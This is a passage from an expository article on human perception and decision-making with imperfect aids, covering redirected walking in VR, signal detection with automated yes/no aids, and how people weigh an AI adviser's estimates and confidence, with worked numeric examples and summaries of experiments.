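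Some of the variation has known causes. In *Exploring Perception-Based Techniques for Redirected Walking in VR* (2025), a survey of 165 papers, Coles, Hmaiti and LaViola report that people miss larger manipulations when they are busy with a mental task, when they touch a real wall as they walk, and when the scene rotates during a blink or a rapid eye movement. People who feel more in control of their movements are more likely to notice the manipulation.

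One result in the survey gives some support to the claim that better signals mislead people further. With a 40° field of view, people accepted virtual turns of between 0.68 and 1.22 times the real turn. With a 110° field of view, the range was 0.67 to 1.44, so exaggerated turns were harder to notice. This fits better with people giving the richer view more weight and losing track of other signals than with people comparing the view with signals from their inner ear. If they had been comparing the two, a fuller view should have made mismatches easier to catch. This is one study, and it did not measure weights.

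Making the view worse does not clearly have the reverse effect. *Sensitivity to Redirected Walking Considering Gaze, Posture, and Luminance* (2025) found no significant difference between thresholds in bright and dim scenes, although dim light may not have blurred the motion enough to matter. Measures of participants' gaze and posture rose with the strength of the redirection, so a device that tracked them might detect a mismatch that its user has not reported.

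### People who do not know to look

Outside experiments, people wearing a faulty headset aren't warned to expect errors. Benda, Cremer and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Translation Gain is Decreased When Virtual Reality Users Are Unaware*, compared people who were warned with people who were not. Their 60 participants moved blocks between virtual tables while saying aloud whatever came to mind. As they walked, the headset increased their virtual speed in steps of 5%, from their true speed to double it. One group knew that their speed would change and had to say after each trial whether it felt normal. A second group knew only that the experimenters were hiding something, and a third knew nothing.

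| What participants knew | Average exaggeration when they first noticed |
|---|---|
| Their speed would change | 1.30 times |
| The experimenters were hiding something | 1.76 times |
| Nothing | 1.73 times |

The standard threshold, calculated from the informed group, was 1.38. Of the 40 people in the other two groups, 15 never noticed at all, even at double speed. The averages leave these people out, so the true figures for the uninformed are higher still. (The paper's text reports the statistical comparisons as if the suspicious group had resembled the informed one, but its table of averages shows otherwise.)

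People who were actively trying to work out the secret did no better than people who had no idea there was one. A general warning that an aid may be wrong might therefore achieve little unless it also specifies which quantity to check.

The effect is larger for hands. In hand redirection, the headset shows the user's hand away from its true position, for example by magnifying each reach. According to *Examining Effects of Technique Awareness on the Detection of Remapped Hands* (Benda, Rheault and colleagues, 2024), the classical methods give a threshold of 1.47 times the true reach, but people who didn't know about the magnification first noticed it, on average, at 3.37 times.

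People can also notice a disagreement and still accept it. Participants in *Rethinking Redirected Walking* noticed a curve at about 5° per metre, twice Steinicke's threshold, but accepted curves of up to 20° per metre. They were exploring a virtual world and had no reason to care where they really were. A driver in fog would presumably be less tolerant.

### Does a gradual change hide an error?

The drift model implies that people should miss a slow change more easily than a sudden one, but the direct evidence is mixed. Coles and colleagues cite some studies in which people were less sensitive to redirection that built up gradually, and others that found no difference. In *Human sensitivity to dynamic rotation gains in head-mounted displays* (Zhang and Kuhl, 2013), people turned through a full circle and judged whether the virtual world had sped up or slowed down on the way. They did equally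 well whether the speed jumped or changed slowly. But each change happened within a single turn, which leaves the senses almost no time to adapt. In the drift model, the error goes unnoticed because the eye adapts over many occasions.

Longer exposure to an error can make people less sensitive to it. In *Shrinking Circles* (Bölling, Stein and colleagues, 2019), 12 people walked back and forth for about 20 minutes while the headset bent their path into a curve with a radius of 9.6 metres, always to the right. Afterwards they needed a stronger curve than before to notice one. Bölling and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people failed to notice that the virtual direction of walking differed by 10° from the real one, but partly compensated for it within a few trials. People can therefore adapt to an error that they cannot report.

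Hypki, Anvari and colleagues, in *Long-term Adaptation in VR* (2026), repeated the exposure over two weeks, with ten people, nine sessions and 200 walks per session. Before any new exposure in each session, participants memorised a straight path and walked 5.75 metres along it without seeing it. From the second day they mostly veered about 1 metre to the right, even after a weekend without the headset. Following the imposed curve exactly would have taken them about 1.7 metres to the side, so they had carried over somewhat more than half of it. This suggests that the simple drift model, in which perception ends up following the aid almost completely, overstates the danger, and that the version with a pull back towards the truth is more accurate.

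The participants' thresholds for noticing a curve did not change over the two weeks. Hypki and colleagues measured thresholds a day after the last exposure, whereas Bölling and colleagues measured them immediately after. The loss of sensitivity may therefore fade sooner than the change in walking.

The veer was much smaller on the two days when a session began with a threshold test. These tests consisted of 60 walks with curves of varying strength to the left and right, and Hypki and colleagues suspect that this variety undid the adaptation. If so, an aid whose errors keep changing direction should do little lasting harm to its user's senses, and an aid that always errs in the same direction is more worrying.

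It is less clear how easily people recover from hand redirection. Hypki and colleagues cite work in which a short period of unaltered hand movements restored normal performance. But Feick, Regitz and Zenner (2025) found that redirection made people significantly less accurate at sensing where their hands were, and that they could not easily regain that accuracy.

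## Adding a machine's yes or no to one's own eyes

When the headset gives a distance, the wearer can see how much it differs from their own estimate. A headset that only beeps when something is on the road gives them no distance to compare. They can tell only whether the signal matches what they see, and when it doesn't, they have to decide which to believe.

Suppose the wearer's sensitivity to objects in the fog is d′ = 1.5. If an object is present on half of all looks, the wearer is right 77% of the time without help. The headset's sensitivity is d′ = 3. It beeps for 93% of objects and 7% of empty roads, so it is right 93% of the time. Its errors are independent of the wearer's.

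### Moving the criterion

Robinson and Sorkin proposed the standard account of this situation, the contingent criterion model, in 1985. The headset first beeps or stays silent, and the wearer then looks at the road with a criterion that depends on which it did. After a beep, the wearer accepts weaker evidence of an object than usual, and after silence, the wearer demands stronger evidence, but how well the wearer sees doesn't change.

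How far the criterion should move depends on p, the probability that an object is there given the verdict. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the best criterion as

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′,

where d′ is the wearer's own sensitivity. After a beep p is 0.933, so c is −2.64 / 1.5 = −1.76. After silence it is +1.76.

A criterion of −1.76 is extreme, since the evidence averages −0.75 from an empty road and +0.75 from an occupied one. After a beep, the ideal wearer should therefore answer "no" only when the road looks emptier than 84% of empty roads do. They would catch just 16% of the headset's errors and overrule 0.6% of its correct verdicts. Correct verdicts are 14 times as common as errors, so overruling them loses 0.57 percentage points, more than half of the 1.05 gained by catching errors. The pair's accuracy rises from 93.3% to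 93.8%, and the wearer overrules the headset on about one look in 60.

The headset's 93% accuracy is a poor guide to whether a beep is correct when objects are rare. If one look in ten contains an object, empty roads produce so many false alarms that only 61% of beeps are correct. The best criterion is then −0.29 after a beep and about 3.2 after silence. A wearer who knew only the headset's overall accuracy would trust its beeps far too much.

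### Benchmarks

How well people use a verdict is hard to judge without knowing what they could have achieved. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people with seven strategies. For the wearer and headset in the fog, the strategies give these results:

| Strategy | What the wearer does | Joint d′ | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both strengths of evidence, giving the better source more weight | 3.35 | 95.3% |
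| Uniform weighting | Averages both strengths of evidence equally | 3.18 | 94.4% |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Moves the criterion by the best amount after each verdict | 3.08 | 93.8% |
| Best decides | Always follows the more sensitive party, here the headset | 3.00 | 93.3% |
| Probability matching | Follows the headset on a random 93% of looks | 2.84 | 92.2% |
| No only if both say no | Answers yes if either party does | 2.75 | 85.3% |
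| Coin flip | Settles every disagreement at random | 2.10 | 85.3% |

Optimal weighting gives a d′ of √(1.5² + 3²) = 3.35. This is the same rule as averaging two distances weighted by their reliability, because d′² is proportional to reliability, and reliabilities add. Both weighting strategies require the aid to show how strong its evidence is, while the other five need only a yes or no. Reducing the headset's evidence to a beep lowers d′ from 3.35 to 3.08.

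Under the coin-flip rule, the wearer gives the shared answer when the two parties agree and is right half the time when they disagree, so the wearer's accuracy is the average of the two parties' accuracies, (77.3 + 93.3) / 2 = 85.3%. Answering no only if both parties do gives the same accuracy but a higher d′, because nearly all the errors are false alarms and d′ isn't lowered by a bias towards yes.

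Copying the headset every time gives 93.3%, better than the last three strategies in the table and within half a percentage point of the best use of its yes or no. A much less sensitive partner can lower performance a lot but improve it very little.

### Sorting an imaginary mineral

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments with students in Australia and analysed data from 108 of them. Participants imagined that they were geologists sorting samples of a fictional mineral. Each sample was a square of blue and orange dots, with the dominant colour taking up about 52% of the square. On aided trials, the aid's verdict came before the square. Participants were told that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they could disagree with it. Each person did 100 trials alone and 100 with the aid, and learned after every answer whether it was right.

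In all three experiments, people were right on about 84 or 85% of trials alone and about 90% with the aid, but they would have done better still by copying the aid. Pooled over the experiments, their sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.54 with the aid. The optimal weighting model overestimated their aided d′ by 1.00, the optimal contingent criterion model by 0.69 and the best decides model by 0.29. The two least efficient models came closest, with probability matching overestimating it by 0.11 and the coin flip model underestimating it by 0.27.

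People can match a strategy's accuracy without using it. Someone who followed the aid on 93% of trials regardless of what they saw would lean far more heavily towards its verdicts than these participants did. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted the contingent criterion model to the data, the average criterion was −0.54 after a yes and +0.60 after a no, while the best values for these people were −1.19 and +1.19. Participants shifted in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Shifts of that size would have suited an aid that was right roughly 78% of the time.

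In the fog, a wearer who shifted their criterion by 0.57 in each direction would be right on 88% of looks. They would catch 57% of the headset's errors, compared with the ideal wearer's 16%, but overrule 9% of its correct verdicts. So underusing a good aid offers some protection if the aid goes wrong, but adds many errors while it works.

In the first and third experiments the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". Given how Bartlett and McCarley generated this number, a verdict with a strength of 2.14 would be wrong about once in 600 times, and one with a strength of 0.2 about once in three. People could have deferred to the aid when the number was high and trusted their eyes when it was low, but they did no better with the numbers than the students in the second experiment did without them. Participants were told only that a higher rating meant the aid was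 more likely to be correct, and Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people skipped the number to save effort. Li and Steyvers's participants did learn to use displayed confidence, but they saw familiar percentages and had no evidence of their own to combine with them.

### Better aids, less efficient use

These experiments tested only one level of reliability, so they couldn't show whether people adjust properly to better or worse aids. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, published in 2020, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance and the 60% aid did not. But people came close to the best result possible with the 60% aid, and fell far short of the best result possible with the 96% aid.

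This is less paradoxical than it sounds. A 60% aid deserves to be nearly ignored, so someone who underuses every aid will look sensible with a bad one. The table gives the results for the wearer in the fog if they always shift their criterion by 0.57, whatever the headset's accuracy:

| Headset correct | Best criterion after a yes | Best possible result | Result with a fixed shift of 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
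| 60% | −0.27 | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| 85% | −1.16 | 87.7% | 85.6% |
| 93% | −1.76 | 93.8% | 88.4% |
| 96% | −2.12 | 96.1% | 89.3% |

Real people probably shift somewhat more for a better aid, but the table needs only that they don't shift enough more.

The best shift also depends on how hard the task is, because the wearer's own d′ is in the denominator of the formula for the best criterion. Halving their sensitivity doubles the shift they should make. If thicker fog cut their d′ to 0.75, the fixed shift would leave them 80% accurate, while copying the headset would make them 93% accurate. In clear conditions, with a d′ of 3, the fixed shift would lower their accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

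Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions in *Leaving money on the table*. Their 127 participants did a signal detection task with and without an aid, and task difficulty and the aid's reliability varied between participants. Participants fell short of the best strategy in every condition and lost substantial accuracy as a result. The shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The researchers conclude that people don't increase their dependence enough when the aid gets better or their own task gets harder.

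Another laboratory measured efficiency by speed. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked 36 students to sort shapes into ellipses and circles with an aid that was right 82% of the time, one that was right 50% of the time, or none. Even when the aid's suggestion was correct, people generally processed the shape no more efficiently than they did alone. However, the sample leans towards people who use aids cautiously, because Zhang and colleagues excluded the four participants who depended most on the better aid. These participants were wrong on most of the difficult trials where it misled them, which Zhang and colleagues took to mean that they had not engaged with the task.

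### Knives and faces

People used an aid even less efficiently in a simulated baggage search, which is closer to real work, than the students did with the squares of dots. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of luggage, with a 93% reliable aid that gave its diagnosis as text. Three experiments varied when the diagnosis appeared, how certain people could be of what the knife looked like, and how often a knife was present. Performance was similar in all three and was closest to what the coin-flip model predicts.

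Experiments on face matching gave much the same result. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five online experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, first unaided and then with a line reading "Computer says: same" or "Computer says: different". The verdicts came from a real face recognition network. It had made no errors on these photographs, so Carragher and Hancock reversed its verdict on a few pairs, mostly those that were hardest for it to classify. Participants got no feedback on their answers.

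The table shows the results for the four groups with the more accurate aids in the first four experiments. The last column is what coin flips would have given, calculated as the average of the two accuracies:

| What participants saw or knew | Aid alone | People alone | People with the aid | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, accuracy disclosed | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Verdict with a similarity score, accuracy disclosed | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
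| Verdict, accuracy disclosed | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | 84.8% |
| Verdict, described only as correct on "most" trials | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 83.6% |

The aid helped every group, but each stayed well below the aid's accuracy alone and slightly below the coin-flip benchmark. Coin-flip accuracy is the average of the person's and the aid's accuracies even if they tend to fail on the same pairs, so the comparison holds here, where people and the network found some of the same pairs difficult. Benchmarks that assume independent errors, such as optimal weighting, are probably too high for this task. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed the experiments with a full signal detection model and also found that people came closest to the least efficient strategies.

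Neither telling people how accurate the aid was nor showing them its similarity score made a detectable difference. The score ran from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5 for a match. The aid's only two errors had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than any correct verdict, so participants could have caught both by distrusting only borderline scores. People whose aid was right 55% of the time did about as well as they had alone, even when they had not been told its accuracy. They must have had some sense that it was poor, or given little weight to any verdict.

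In the fifth experiment, one version of the aid was wrong only on pairs that more than 89% of people had judged correctly alone. Carragher and Hancock expected people to spot these errors and beat the aid. But people often failed to correct the errors, and they overruled many of the aid's correct verdicts. The same person can therefore both underuse and overuse an aid, and people who give it little weight on average may still miss its obvious mistakes.

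Professionals also disregard machine signals. According to PSNet's *Clinically missed cancer* (2015), a summary of a study of breast X-rays, a computer system helped radiologists make fewer diagnostic errors, but they ignored more than two-thirds of its prompts. Some of the ignored prompts may have been wrong, so that share alone doesn't measure how much the radiologists underused the system.

### Why people hold back

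One explanation is that people are slow to move their criterion, whatever the reason for moving it. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", after the β that stands for the observer's bias, and they also see it when no machine is involved, for instance when signals become more common or errors are penalized more heavily. On this account, people overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong. A rival account is that people adopt the aid's answer on some trials and ignore it on the others, so they would overrule it just as often when their own evidence is weak as when it is strong.

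Both models fitted Bartlett and McCarley's data almost equally well, so the data could not separate them. The two researchers preferred the sluggish criterion, partly because the rival model fitted best only if people's rates of deferring were spread evenly between never and always, which seemed implausible. But too small a shift may not explain all of the lost accuracy. Under the sluggish-criterion model, a typical participant who shifted by the average amount should have been right on 92 or 93% of trials, and the actual figure was about 90%. Large differences between people or a second kind of inefficiency could account for the gap.

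In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) asked participants to judge from numerical readings whether a signal was present. The readings separated signal from noise more clearly for one group than for the other. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which a person randomly chooses on each trial between shifting their criterion and deferring to the machine on some fraction of trials. The model doesn't explain why people would alternate like this, but it suggests that the results don't come from a single inefficient strategy.

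Probability matching predicts more specifically that people will follow a 93% accurate aid 93% of the time. The face-matching results rule this out as a general explanation. If people chose at random when to defer, the share of disagreements they settled in the aid's favour would equal their actual gain in accuracy divided by the gain from always copying the aid. That share is (83.5 − 75.5) / (97.6 − 75.5), or 36%, for the first group in the table and between 37 and 49% for the other three, all far below the aid's accuracy.

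People may also lose trust when they see an aid fail. Zhang and colleagues describe evidence that people expect automation to be perfect, so each error lowers their opinion of it more than it should. They cite an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which an aid was right 75% of the time, whatever people had been told about it. People who had heard that it was 60 or 75% reliable underestimated it, and people who had heard 90% were more accurate. If visible errors drive underuse, people should rely on an aid less after each error they notice, judge it more harshly if it fails on easy cases, and use it better if they rarely find out that it was wrong. The results here don't fit the last prediction. The face-matching participants got no feedback, and in the first experiment the aid erred on only two of 84 pairs, yet they used it less efficiently than the students with the dots, who learned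 of every error. But the tasks differ in too many ways to settle the question, and people could distrust a machine before it has made any mistakes.

In a 2020 talk, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley reported that people working with a d′ = 3 aid were less efficient than pairs of people working together. People may discount machines in particular, but the difference could also arise if they shift too little towards any partner's judgment. Two people usually have similar sensitivity, so neither needs to shift very far towards the other, and shifting too little would reduce their efficiency less.

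Finally, people may overrule the aid because they want to contribute. Someone who copies a 97.6% accurate aid has nothing left to do, and the face-matching instructions asked participants to correct the aid when they thought it was wrong. A person with this motive would overrule the aid while believing it is better than they are, whereas a person who distrusts it would underestimate its accuracy. Asking people to estimate the aid's accuracy and then measuring how often they overrule it would help tell the two explanations apart. Higher stakes should also weaken the wish to contribute. In Bartlett and McCarley's third experiment, people gained or lost 5 points per answer, and they did not use the aid credibly better. But everyone received the same 10 Australian dollars whatever their score, so overruling the aid could lose them points but not money.

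## Weighing an AI adviser's estimate and its confidence

An AI adviser can report its confidence along with its estimate, whereas a beep doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is. This lets a person weight each piece of advice separately, relying on the adviser when its confidence is high and on themselves when it is low. People do adjust their reliance this way, but not enough. They also give their own judgment more weight than its accuracy justifies, which is called egocentric discounting. They might do so because they doubt the adviser, because they overrate themselves, or because they can't work out the right weight from what they know about both.

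### Seven advisers

In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), Zonca, Giampino and colleagues tested these explanations with 89 people, 46 in one experiment and 43 in another. On each trial, participants watched dots move on a screen for half a second. Between 30 and 60% of the dots moved in the same direction, and the rest appeared and disappeared at random. Participants drew a line to show the common direction and stated the probability that it was accurate, meaning within 10° of the true direction. They then saw an artificial adviser's line and confidence next to their own, drew a final line, and were shown the true direction. They earned more money for accurate lines.

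Each participant worked with seven advisers, for 54 trials each. The experimenters built every adviser from the participant's own record. One adviser matched the participant in accuracy, average confidence and metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence on each trial separated right answers from wrong ones. Each of the other six differed from the participant in only one of these.

Influence measures advice-taking. It is the distance the participant moved towards the adviser divided by the distance between their first answers. If the participant's first line is at 40°, the adviser's is at 90° and the participant's final line is at 58°, the influence is 18/50 = 0.36. Influence is the weight the participant gives the adviser's answer, as in the fog example.

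To find how much influence the adviser should have had, Zonca and colleagues built a Bayesian model that received both lines and both confidence figures on each trial, as the participant did. The model started with no estimate of either party's accuracy, average confidence or metacognitive sensitivity. It calculated the most probable direction, received the true one, and updated its estimates of both parties for the next trial. The researchers had fitted the model to 7,680 simulated advisers generated by the same algorithm as those in the experiment, so, unlike the participants, it began with a good estimate of how such advisers' errors relate to their confidence. This advantage may explain some of the gap between people and the model.

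### Too little, and too evenly

Advice helped. In the first experiment, accuracy rose from 42% to 51%, averaged over the seven advisers. But participants' average influence was 0.36, when advisers and participants were on average equally accurate and 0.5 would have been right. The table shows how far their final accuracy fell short of the model's, in percentage points:

| How the adviser differed from the participant | Shortfall, first experiment | Shortfall, second experiment |
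|---|---|---|
| Accurate 20 points more often | 12 | 10 |
| Confidence high when right, low when wrong | 8 | 6 |
| No difference | 4 | 4 |
| 20 points less confident on average | 4 | Not significant |
| 20 points more confident on average | 3 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Accurate 20 points less often | 1 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Confidence unrelated to accuracy | 0 | Not significant |

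People fell furthest short of the score they could have reached when they had the best advisers, as they did with yes-or-no aids. With the most accurate adviser, they gained 16 points in the first experiment but still finished 6 points below the adviser. The comparison with the adviser does not depend on the model, because anyone could have matched the adviser's score by copying its line.

Giving an equally noisy partner a weight of 0.36 instead of the ideal 0.5 adds only about 4% to the noise. Underweighting the partner matters more when the partner is much better. In the fog, for example, a wearer who gave the eye and the headset equal weight would do worse than one who copied the headset. Even the most accurate adviser's average influence on participants stayed below 0.5.

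So most of the loss came from participants not varying the weight enough. Zonca and colleagues' regression estimates imply that participants gave an adviser about 0.06 more influence when it was 20 points more accurate than they were, whereas the model would have given it about 0.17 more. Participants also gave about 0.06 more influence to an adviser that was 20 points more confident on average but no more accurate.

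When an adviser is always very confident, it makes sense to rescale its confidence figures. If its confidence averages 80%, a reading of 80% is ordinary, but a reading of 95% may be informative. People did rescale, but only by about two fifths as much as the model did.

They also made too little use of the adviser's confidence on each trial, which was often informative. They responded to changes in their own confidence almost as strongly as the model did, but the shortfall in their response to changes in the adviser's confidence was about seven times as large. Unlike Li and Steyvers's participants, they had formed their own opinion first and had to weigh the adviser's confidence against it.

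### Telling people the figures

Participants gave the adviser about a third of the weight even though they rated it about as accurate as themselves, so misjudging its relative accuracy doesn't seem to explain the low weight. At the end of each block of trials, they estimated their own accuracy at 55% on average and the adviser's at 56%. The true figures were 46% and 45%, so they overestimated both. They could also tell that the more accurate adviser was better than they were and the less accurate one worse. But they could not learn from feedback which adviser's confidence to take seriously. Their accuracy estimates for the advisers with the most and the least informative confidence did not differ significantly.

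In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues therefore showed participants a screen before each block with their own and the adviser's accuracy and average confidence. A graph showed how each party's confidence was distributed when it was right and when it was wrong. Participants now recognised the differences between the advisers, but the advisers' average influence was 0.35 and participants' weights were no closer to the model's overall. Performance improved somewhat where the information had been hardest to learn, with the gain from the adviser with informative confidence rising from 11 to 15 points. Otherwise, knowing an adviser's qualities did not change how much weight participants gave its advice.

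Zonca and colleagues describe two separate errors. People have a constant preference for their own judgment. They also respond to every relevant difference in the right direction but too weakly, as Bartlett and McCarley's students did when they moved their criterion.

Participants differed a great deal in how well they used advice. The third whose weights were closest to the model's gained an average of 13 points from advice, while the third furthest from it gained between 0 and 2 points with most advisers and lost 4 with the least accurate one. Zonca and colleagues formed these groups from the same trials on which they measured the gains, so some difference was bound to appear. People who were more overconfident, or whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, used advice less well.

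### People and machines as advisers

All seven advisers were plainly artificial, but that may not be why people discounted them. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to another person's. In one of their seven experiments, 52 people chose which of two noisy patches contained a striped pattern, then saw the choice of "another participant" or "a computer algorithm" and could switch. The same rules generated both advisers' choices, so the two were equally good. The advice disagreed with the participant on 36% of trials, and participants switched on 29.5% of those. The odds of switching were about four times as high when the advice was attributed to the algorithm.

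Even with this preference, people kept their own answers too often. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants, so when the two disagreed, each was about equally likely to be right, and an impartial person would have switched about half the time.

In the other experiments, participants watched an agent make choices and rated how confident it seemed, from 0 to 100. They rated a robot at 54 and another person at 46 for the same behaviour. When the machine was labelled "computer algorithm" and had no picture, it got 57 and the person 48. For questions about countries' populations, the machine got 63 and the person 59. The difference disappeared when the task was to name the emotion on a face, which people may not expect machines to do well. Participants also rated quick answers as more confident, but speed is a poor cue for software because it may have nothing to do with how certain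 the answer is.

Beliefs about accuracy explain part of the gap in perceived confidence between machines and people. Colombatto and Fleming showed people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, then made them equally accurate. People still rated the formerly better one as more confident, by 59 to 55. That 4-point gap is smaller than the 8 to 12 points between machines and people in the visual tasks, so something besides expected accuracy may be involved.

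Together with Zonca and colleagues' results, this points to a weakness in how people weigh advice. They give extra influence to advisers that seem confident on average, and they see confidence in machines that have expressed none. But nobody has yet shown that seeing confidence in a machine leads people to give it extra influence. Colombatto and Fleming did not ask how confident the advisers seemed in the switching experiment, so people may have followed the algorithm just because they thought it was more accurate.

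### When the two share evidence

So far, the best weights have depended on the sources making unrelated errors. When a person and an AI look at the same photograph, their errors are often related, because the same glare or shadow misleads both. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together.

Correlated errors add a term to the variance of a weighted average, 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Eσ_H, where σ_E and σ_H are the standard deviations of the eye and the headset. Minimising the variance again gives the headset's best weight:

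w = (σ_E² − ρσ_Eσ_H) / (σ_E² + σ_H² − 2ρσ_Eσ_H).

With ρ = 0 this is the familiar rule. In the fog, the results are:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on headset | Best possible noise | Noise if the wearer keeps using 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 4.5 cm | 4.5 cm |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 4.8 cm | 4.9 cm |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 5.0 cm | 5.3 cm |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 4.7 cm | 5.7 cm |

At a correlation of 0.5, the eye's estimate gets no weight. Its error is then the headset's error plus 8.7 cm of unrelated noise, so it adds no information to the headset's reading. In general, the noisier source becomes useless when the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 5/10.

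Above that point, the best weight on the eye's estimate is negative. If fog makes both the eye and the headset overestimate distance, the eye much more so, then an eye estimate well beyond the headset's suggests that the headset's is also too far. The wearer should therefore adjust the headset's estimate away from the eye's. Hardly anyone could do this by instinct, and it requires knowing the correlation accurately.

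Treating correlated sources as independent is called correlation neglect. In the fog, it makes the wearer's estimate only modestly less precise, with noise of 5.3 cm instead of 5.0. The larger effect is overconfidence, since the wearer believes the noise is 4.5 cm. The two sources also agree more often than independent ones would, and the wearer takes each agreement as confirmation.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use a medical example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* to show that the value of a second opinion depends on whether its errors are independent of the first. One patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and raises a flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both raise a flag and their errors are independent, it is 83.1%. But if the AI merely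 reproduced the doctor's reading, the chance would still be 6.5%. A doctor who didn't know which was the case would not know how much weight to give the AI's agreement.

### Radiologists and an AI's predictions

The best-known evidence that professionals neglect correlation comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had at least 140 professional radiologists judge how likely it was that X-rays showed various diseases. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they had contextual information about the case that the AI lacked.

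The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not, on average. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement from AI to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as statistically independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, Agarwal and colleagues recommend having either a radiologist or the AI handle most cases alone, and only rarely showing a radiologist the AI's prediction.

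The conclusion that the radiologists made two errors rests on a model of how they changed their minds. In the model, a person's final odds depend on their own assessment and the AI's, each with an adjustable weight, and the person ignores any overlap between the two. This model fitted the radiologists' answers better than 11 alternatives. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of pneumonia at 2 to 1 and the AI's evidence multiplies the odds by 4. A radiologist who used both fully, as if they were independent, would end at 8 to 1. One who gave the AI's evidence only half its full weight would multiply the odds by the square root of 4 and end at 4 to 1. If the AI had mostly noticed the same shadow as the radiologist, the right answer might be close to 2 to 1, so even the second radiologist would be too confident.

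The same kind of model did less well in another setting. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people judged the chance that the person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "more likely" over or under 21, and judged again. (The "DGP", or data-generating process, is the unexplained way the AI reached its verdicts.) Across 60,252 pairs of judgments, people moved towards the verdict by 7 percentage points on average. They moved most when they were nearly certain and the AI contradicted them, whereas a verdict of fixed strength would move people most when they were undecided. On average, an "over 21" verdict had no effect on people who already put the chance at about 62% or more.

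Two rival models therefore predicted people's answers better. One assumes that people change their opinion only if it conflicts with the AI's verdict, and then move only part of the way towards it. These participants hardly used agreement as evidence, which is the opposite of what correlation neglect would produce. But they saw only a verdict, while the radiologists saw predictions that varied in strength from case to case. The pattern was the same in the half of participants who knew how the AI had been trained and how often it was right, which fits Zonca and colleagues' finding that such information changes little.

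### Doubting the AI or overrating oneself

Underweighting an AI's evidence and overrating one's own can lead to the same decision. Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false. A person's own knowledge justifies 70% confidence that it is true, and an AI puts the chance at 20%. If the two are independent, the combined odds are (0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.58, or a 37% chance, so the person should answer "false". Someone who gives the AI's evidence only half the weight it deserves gets 54%. Someone who gives it full weight, but feels 90% sure where 70% is warranted, gets 69%. Both answer "true", but the first needs to learn how reliable the AI is, while the second needs to learn how reliable their own judgment is.

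Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025) separated an AI's estimate from its confidence in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants classified statements as true or false, either with or without seeing the probability that each was true according to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so statements given a 90% chance of being true were true 90% of the time.

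When a calibrated AI is 95% confident, someone who always follows it will be right 95% of the time, so anyone who is right less often must have under-responded to it. Participants were right significantly less often than the AI when it was confident. At least 7.7% of their wrong answers came from errors in combining the AI's estimate with their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly affected the quality of their own information.

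By comparing judgments with and without the AI's figure, the economists estimated how strongly people's beliefs responded to each source. People responded about the right amount to the AI but too strongly to their own information, so almost all the under-response came from overconfidence in themselves. The radiologist study had instead attributed it to too little faith in the AI. Radiologists and members of the public may really differ, since the tasks, the training and the AI systems were all different. The estimate also assumes that all participants combine the two sources by the same rule.

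Participants in Zonca and colleagues' study were overconfident on individual trials, where they were on average 69% confident and 46% accurate. Yet at the end of a block, they rated themselves and the adviser as equally accurate. Telling them the true figures reduced their confidence only to 63%. A person can accept that they are right half the time and still feel sure about a particular answer. If this feeling is what competes with the advice, telling people about the adviser does not address the main problem, which is their confidence in their own answers.

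For their fact-checkers, the economists found that the best arrangement was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to leave the uncertain cases to people. Showing people the AI's figure for those cases added almost nothing. If people had to make every decision, showing them the figure did help, and a coarse signal with three levels worked about as well as the exact probability.

### When adding a person makes the AI worse

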